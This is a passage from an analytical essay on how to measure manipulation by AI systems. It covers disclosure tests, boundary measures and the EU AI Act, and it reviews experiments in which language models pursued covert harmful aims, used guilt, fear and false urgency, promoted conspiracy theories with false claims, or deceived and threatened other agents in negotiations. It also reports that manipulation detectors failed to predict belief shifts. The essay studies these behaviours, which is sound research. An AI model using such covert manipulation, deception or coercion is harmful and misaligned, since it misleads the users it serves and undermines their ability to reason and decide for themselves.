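The condition about deliberation is the hardest to measure. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that testimony and useful rules of thumb also bypass conscious deliberation. The traveller who takes the honest guide's word may not deliberate at all, so a monitor that looked for quick, unreflective choices would flag him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation more narrowly, as deliberately circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason. To apply that definition,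 we would still need a model of how the target would have reasoned without the interference.

### A disclosure test

Covertness seems easier to measure, since we could ask people whether they knew what a system was doing. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may be wrong about this, and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes. A better method is to tell people how the influence works and see whether they behave differently. Susser and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence can take it into account like any other. If they are right, influence that depends on being hidden should disappear once people are told about it.

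The disclosure test computes the score twice, once as usual and once with the explanation added:

c(told) = D( p(b | a, s, told) ‖ p(b | s) ).

Here the baseline p(b | s) is the traveller's 50/50 choice with no guide. Before disclosure, every guide in this table scores 0.531 bits.

| Guide | What we tell her | Chance she takes the road he favours | Score after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guide | He is reporting what he saw, to help her cross | 90% | 0.531 bits |
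| Liar | He is trying to mislead her | 50% | 0 bits |
| Bully who means it | He will set the dog on her only to make her obey | 90% | 0.531 bits |
| Guide who stings her pride | He mentioned her age to provoke her | 50% to 90% | 0 to 0.531 bits |

The test separates lying from informing, because the lie works only while she doesn't know what the liar is doing. It doesn't separate threatening from informing, because the bully has already told her what he will do, and knowing why he is doing it doesn't make the dog less dangerous. Detecting a threat requires a second test, of whether he made refusing worse for her than it would have been without him.

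Carroll and colleagues hold that someone who is aware of an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, while someone who is aware but doesn't agree is being coerced. By that definition, the bully would be coercing, but so would the brother who openly makes his sister feel guilty until she visits their grandmother. His pressure may be wrong, but he hasn't threatened her with anything except more guilt.

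The explanation needs careful wording. If it tells the traveller that the liar always names the wrong bridge, she can do the opposite of what he wants, which restores his score just as it did on repeated trips. We would also have to check the direction of the change, for example with Dahl's M, which falls from +0.4 to −0.4. The explanation should also describe the guide's method without correcting his facts. Otherwise, an honest guide who has confused the bridges would lose his influence just as the liar would.

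### Telling people about defaults

People often keep responding to an influence after learning about it. In *Warning: You are about to be nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked university alumni and newspaper readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments someone would want if she were near death and too ill to say. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form had an answer already ticked, which favoured prolonging life on some forms and comfort on others.

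Half the participants learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and half only afterwards. The warning explained what a default is and that another group had the opposite one, so nobody had reason to take the default as advice.

| When they learned about the defaults | Chose comfort with comfort default | Chose comfort with prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
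| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |

The warning weakened the default's effect but didn't remove it, although among people who were warned, the effect was statistically significant only for dialysis and for the average of the five treatments. People could also leave a decision to somebody else, so we can treat the averages as a single choice among three options. If both defaults are equally common, the warning reduces the mutual information between default and choice from 0.030 bits to 0.011. The gap in percentage points keeps 57% of its size, but the score keeps only about 35%, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap when effects are small. Anyone who uses the disclosure test has to specify which measure should persist after disclosure, and how much of it.

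Later research found even less evidence that disclosure weakens nudges. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* pooled 117 effects from 23 publications and found that transparency made nudges somewhat more effective at changing behaviour. However, 88% of the effects came from defaults, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that disclosing digital defaults in advance increased compliance with them. *Defaults at Work* cites several experiments in which disclosing a nudge's presence, mechanism or goal didn't significantly reduce its effect.

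These results could mean that defaults don't depend on ignorance and so aren't manipulative in the hidden sense, but an effect can also survive disclosure for other reasons. Changing a ticked box takes effort, whether or not someone knows why it is ticked. A frank notice may also make the organisation behind the default seem more trustworthy, in which case the notice itself influences the choice.

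Loewenstein and colleagues partly ruled out effort as an explanation by having everyone fill in a second form with nothing ticked in advance. Among people who had learned about the defaults only after the first form, those whose first form favoured comfort still chose it 11 points more often. The researchers suggest that the first default may have changed how people thought about the decision. If it did, the test doesn't show whether people discovered good reasons for the ticked answer or invented reasons to justify it.

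The notices also varied in how much they explained. *Nudgeability* describes transparency as making people aware of a nudge's presence and purpose, so that they can recognise how and why it would affect them. Loewenstein and colleagues told people that a default existed and what it favoured, but not why defaults work. A score might persist after a partial explanation like this but not after a full one.

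### Telling people about a chatbot's tactics

Disclosure made much more difference in an experiment with a manipulative chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a language model for advice. The model had a hidden, harmful aim related to the topic, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and could open a label to see the exact tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

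On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the disclosures moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. Those with the disclosures moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

By the disclosure test, most of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing what it was doing. But every participant talked to the same manipulative chatbot, so we don't know whether an honest one would have lost influence after the same warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that it might have. In that experiment, one notice said that the chatbot had been instructed to change people's opinion using "facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions". Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion. Some of the chatbot's facts may have been wrong, but people may also discount good evidence when they learn that somebody wants to persuade them.

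The honest guide's influence of 0.531 bits might therefore also fall if we told the traveller that the guide was trying to change her route. A researcher could allow for this by giving equivalent notices about honest and manipulative influencers and comparing how much each one's influence falls. The extra fall for the manipulator would be better evidence of hidden influence than the manipulator's total fall.

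The researcher also needs to know which tactics to disclose. Smith and colleagues had the chatbot choose at most one tactic before writing each reply, and took the tactic labels from its plan. They had tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two people who labelled 100 replies agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Outside an experiment, nobody would normally have a list of the manipulator's tactics.

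### Crossing a boundary

Another suggestion is that manipulation bypasses the boundary a person uses to control what affects her. A bacterium, for example, lets some substances in through channels in its membrane, but something that punctures the membrane gets in regardless. The mathematical version of such a boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings. Once we know the state of the blanket, the surroundings provide no further information about what happens inside.

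Andrew Critch proposed measuring violations of the boundary with mutual information. At each step, the measure is

I( inside and actions next ; surroundings now | inside, actions and perceptions now ).

The measure is zero if the outside world affects the person only through her perceptions. It would correctly be positive for an electrode that stimulates her brain directly. But the liar's words reach the traveller through her ears, just as the honest guide's do. Once we know what she heard, what the guide knows about the bridges doesn't help us predict her next thought, so both guides score zero.

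To detect the liar, we would have to draw the Markov blanket around the target's reasoning instead of her senses. Tom Everitt doubts that this is easy. We would have to define the blanket so that covert information from her eyes and ears bypasses it while other information passes through it. That requires a model of which thoughts count as her own reasoning, and anyone with such a model could already identify the covert information without the blanket.

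### The EU's legal test

Lawmakers have combined several of these conditions. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems in Article 5. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation. Under its first clause, a prohibited system

1. uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
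2. has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by "appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision";
3. thereby causes a decision that the person would not otherwise have made; and
4. does so in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

An influence score is relevant only to the third condition. The other conditions prevent some of the errors of a test based only on benefit. An AI doctor that truthfully warned a nervous patient about bleeding would not break the rule even if she stopped taking her tablets, because its technique was honest. An AI doctor that lied to get her to take them would probably not break it either, because the lie improved her health. The rule therefore permits much beneficial manipulation, as well as lies that do only minor harm, such as wasting someone's afternoon.

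Franklin and colleagues complain that the text doesn't define its main terms. They propose identifying manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness, though they accept that covertness misses open guilt trips. For a decision to be informed, they require comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence and the absence of manipulation. If a court adopted that last requirement, any manipulative technique would make the decision uninformed by definition, so requiring proof that the decision was uninformed would add little to requiring proof of a manipulative technique.

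They also object that the text covers distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. A system could gradually change what someone wants and cause a harmful decision much later, when the connection would be hard to prove. Even for an immediate decision, a court has to estimate what this particular person would have decided without the technique, and how well she would have understood the choice. An experiment can estimate the average effect across many users, but some of them would have made the same decision anyway.

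## What do experiments on people and language models show?

Experiments on people and language models show that the size of an effect is a poor guide to the kind of influence that produced it. In several experiments, helpful and harmful influence changed minds by similar amounts. Where the effects differed, the difference often depended on the comparison group or the target.

Researchers in this field rarely calculate KL divergences and usually report belief shifts or odds ratios instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. If 50% of people change their minds after a conversation and 25% do after reading a leaflet, the odds are 1 and 1/3, so the odds ratio is 3. Like an influence score, both measures depend only on how the target's responses change.

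### Do manipulative tactics increase the effect?

Google DeepMind tested this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it or reading about it. About two-thirds discussed it with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the model had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one side.

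The researchers looked for eight tactics they call manipulative cues. These include appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (casting another group as bad or to blame). They counted cues only in the public policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

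To measure the effect, they divided participants by their starting view. People who began on the opposite side "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. People who began neutral or in agreement "strengthened" their view if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Topic and change | Instructed to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
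| Policy, flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance, flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health, flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In public policy, the instructions more than tripled the rate of cues, but the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in effect. With both versions, similar shares of participants agreed to sign a petition (40% and 39%) and to give up part of their bonus for a donation (15% for both). The effects could still have differed, since the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about nine percentage points for flipped views.

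The finance and health results are less clear. Instructions to manipulate significantly increased strengthening in finance, and both strengthening and flipping in health. These were the only significant differences among twelve comparisons, which covered three topics and four outcomes. Manipulative tactics may therefore make a model more persuasive in some settings, but nobody counted the manipulative cues in these conversations. Participants also rated the model as more knowledgeable and more helpful when it had the manipulative instructions, which may instead explain the health results.

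The health results also show how much an odds ratio depends on the baseline. When the model had instructions to manipulate, 59% of eligible participants strengthened their view in health, compared with 49% in finance. Yet the odds ratio relative to the cards is only 1.04 in health, against 4.76 in finance, because the health cards were much more persuasive. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from focus groups and the finance cards as the opinions of analysts, which they suggest may explain why the health cards persuaded more people.

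Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations where people changed less, while othering and casting doubt on outside sources were more common where people changed more. These correlations may not show the effects of these cues, since a model might appeal to guilt only after a participant has resisted its other arguments.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment with 233 people. Each participant rated four options in situations such as buying a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. One option was best and three were harmful. One version of the language model GPT-4o had a hidden aim of steering people to a particular harmful option. Another had the same aim and a list of established manipulation strategies, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

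The list made almost no difference to how often people switched to a harmful option. The rates were 61.4% without it and 59.6% with it for financial decisions, and 42.3% and 41.5% for emotional decisions. The list may have made the manipulation easier to notice, though. In the financial group, 28.9% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the model had the list, compared with 13.2% when it had the hidden aim but not the list. This wasn't a comparison between manipulation and honest persuasion, because the model without the list was also told to consider the vulnerabilities in each participant's personality.

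### Can a manipulation detector predict belief shifts?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relationship between whether a detector flagged a conversation as manipulative and how much the participant's beliefs shifted. This suggests that manipulation doesn't reliably produce larger effects. For the paper's PUPPET dataset, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim and could choose from a list of manipulative tactics, while in others it was told to be neutral. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average change, ignoring direction, was 15.7 points.

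They then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion, which gave nine measures. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief shift, none significant. The ninth, at 0.137, rated how persuasive the conversation was, which isn't a measure of manipulation.

Belief shifts were partly predictable. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a conversation and the person's starting belief, and asked it to predict the final belief. Its predicted shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ones. The starting belief probably helped, since someone who begins at 95 can't move up much. The detectors' verdicts, however, were of almost no use in predicting the shifts.

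It's also possible that the detectors were bad at recognising manipulation, which is hard for people too. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic label for only 55% of the 98 replies they both read. The near-zero correlations are therefore good evidence that a detector's output and a measured effect can't substitute for each other, but weaker evidence that manipulation itself has no bearing on the size of the effect.

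### Do helpful and harmful aims have different effects?

Shen and colleagues gave the model either a harmful or a prosocial hidden aim. When a user said she was lonely, for example, the harmful aim might be to make her depend on the chatbot, and the prosocial one to support her without undermining her independence. The instructions were otherwise identical. In both cases, the model had to conceal its aim and was allowed to use the same manipulative tactics.

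They report that the odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the aim was harmful (an odds ratio of 2.01), but they don't report the average size of the shift for each aim. To calculate the odds ratio, somebody had to decide which beliefs were harmful.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows how much such judgments matter. They also tested a neutral version of the model, with instructions to help participants. The last column of this table adds up the switches to the best option and to a harmful one:

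| Decisions | Model | Switched to best option | Switched to harmful option | All switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 31.7% | 28.3% | 60.0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 5.3% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and strategies | 4.4% | 59.6% | 64.0% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 28.2% | 12.8% | 41.0% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 11.7% | 42.3% | 54.0% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and strategies | 13.0% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

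The middle columns show the harm clearly. In the last column, the neutral model looks almost as influential as the manipulators for financial decisions, but the study had no group that made decisions without a model, so some people might have switched anyway. The middle columns amount to a benefit test, which the researchers could apply only because they had designed the options and knew which was best. The participants' opinions of the model were much less informative. In the financial group, 86.8% said the model with only a hidden aim was helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

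A comparison of misleading with correcting comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model. The model's instructions were to argue either for the theory or against it. Fact-checks in the first three experiments rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so arguing for them usually meant misleading people. The table shows the average belief shift in points out of 100, and the share of false claims among those the model made in favour of the theories:

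| Model | Belief raised by | Belief lowered by | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the difference between raising and lowering belief isn't statistically significant. A reward for belief shift, like the one in the Old Bailey experiment, would therefore be about as large for misleading people as for correcting them. The models that made the most false claims didn't have the largest effects. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than Gemini 3 Pro, with less than half the share of false claims. In a seventh case, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief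 fell by 14.0 points.

Comparing beliefs with the truth easily separates the two directions. Suppose someone starts with 55% confidence in a false theory and moves by the average amount in the first row. If the model argues for the theory, her confidence rises to 68.6%. The KL divergence from her starting belief is 0.056 bits, and she loses 0.52 bits of accuracy. If the model argues against the theory, her confidence falls to 42.9%. The divergence is 0.042 bits, but she gains 0.34 bits of accuracy.

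The model told to argue for the theories shifted beliefs about two-thirds less when it was also told to be accurate. This was partly because in 15% of these conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect. A smaller belief shift isn't a sign of honest influence, because the model could still select suggestive facts and leave out their context, as the guide did with his half-truth about the east bridge.

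Costello and colleagues did find that correcting people had larger effects than misleading them on some outcomes. When the unrestricted model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. The difference was sharper in the fourth experiment when participants wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the model argued against it, but rose by at most 8.8 points after any model argued for it.

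Effect sizes may distinguish the two here only because of the subject. Posting about a conspiracy can damage a person's reputation in a way that posting a debunking doesn't. Sharing a false claim about a restaurant or a pension fund isn't embarrassing in that way, so people might pass it on as readily as a true one.

Corrections provide a better test. After the unrestricted model had argued for a theory, participants learned in a second conversation that the model had misled them, and they read rebuttals of its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, both groups had a second conversation, which reversed the effect of arguing for the theories but preserved the effect of arguing against them. This resembles the disclosure test and separates misleading from correcting. But whoever writes the correction has to know which claims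 were false. The second conversation was also an argument against the theory, so it might have lowered belief even if the first conversation had been honest.

### Do persuasion, deception and coercion have different effects?

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents. It counts information, arguments and framings as persuasion, false information as deception, and threatened or imposed penalties as coercion. In one experiment, two agents negotiated on behalf of different users and had to agree on a meeting time. One agent, the influencer, was told to get its preferred slot by one of the three methods or, in the baseline, to negotiate fairly.

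The last column is the KL divergence from the baseline, counting only whether the influencer got its preferred slot:

| Instruction | Got preferred slot | No meeting agreed | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.97 bits |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 2.76 bits |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 1.81 bits |

The influencer got its preferred slot in 2.7% of the baseline negotiations. The coercion runs allowed eight turns and the others allowed twelve, so more turns might have produced more agreements under coercion.

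In this experiment, the size of the effect gives only a little information about the kind of influence, with deception working most often. If the three kinds are equally common and we know only that an agent got its preferred slot, the probability that it used deception rises from 33% to 44%. The probability of coercion stays at about a third, and that of persuasion falls to 23%.

The effect also depended on the target. Smith and colleagues scored each result as 1 for the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no meeting. Persuasion lowered the influencer's average score in five of the six pairings where the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise that the influencer then refused. It raised the score in seven of the twelve pairings with the other two targets. Persuasion made the preferred slot more than thirteen times as likely, but it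 had almost no effect on the score averaged over all pairings because failed negotiations offset the gains.

Smith and colleagues labeled the rows of the table based on the instructions they had written for the agents, not on the results of the negotiations. They used language models to check whether the agents followed those instructions.

### How reliable are the labels and the effects?

Models did not always follow their instructions. Two of the Claude models almost never made a threat when told to coerce, so the coercion results include negotiations without threats. Graders also make mistakes. People who checked transcripts from the scheduling negotiation and the paper's other experiments agreed with the model grader on 75% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent had made a threat. Two people who read the same transcript agreed with each other on only 68%.

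Google DeepMind's cue counts have a similar weakness. The model that counted cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged, it matched ordinary readers' judgments only 57% of the time. Experts who looked at a few of these replies agreed slightly more with the model than with the ordinary readers, but not much with either. The exact figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore uncertain, though a gap that wide is unlikely to come entirely from the model's errors.

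All four studies of people measured beliefs or choices shortly after the conversation. Misleading and informing might have similar effects that day but different effects a month later, just as the liar's influence disappears once the traveller has seen the river. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. None of the experiments above tested whether increases in such beliefs last as long. If they fade sooner, measuring again later would help to distinguish misleading from informing, at least for beliefs that people can eventually check.

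The stakes were also low, because researchers can't ethically put participants at risk of serious financial harm. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices and excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions, who might be easier to manipulate. Google DeepMind's participants risked a bonus of a few dollars at most. People might check advice more carefully if their savings depended on it, or follow it more readily if they were desperate. The evidence on threats comes entirely from AI agents, which have no savings and can't be hurt, because none of the studies of people examined coercion.
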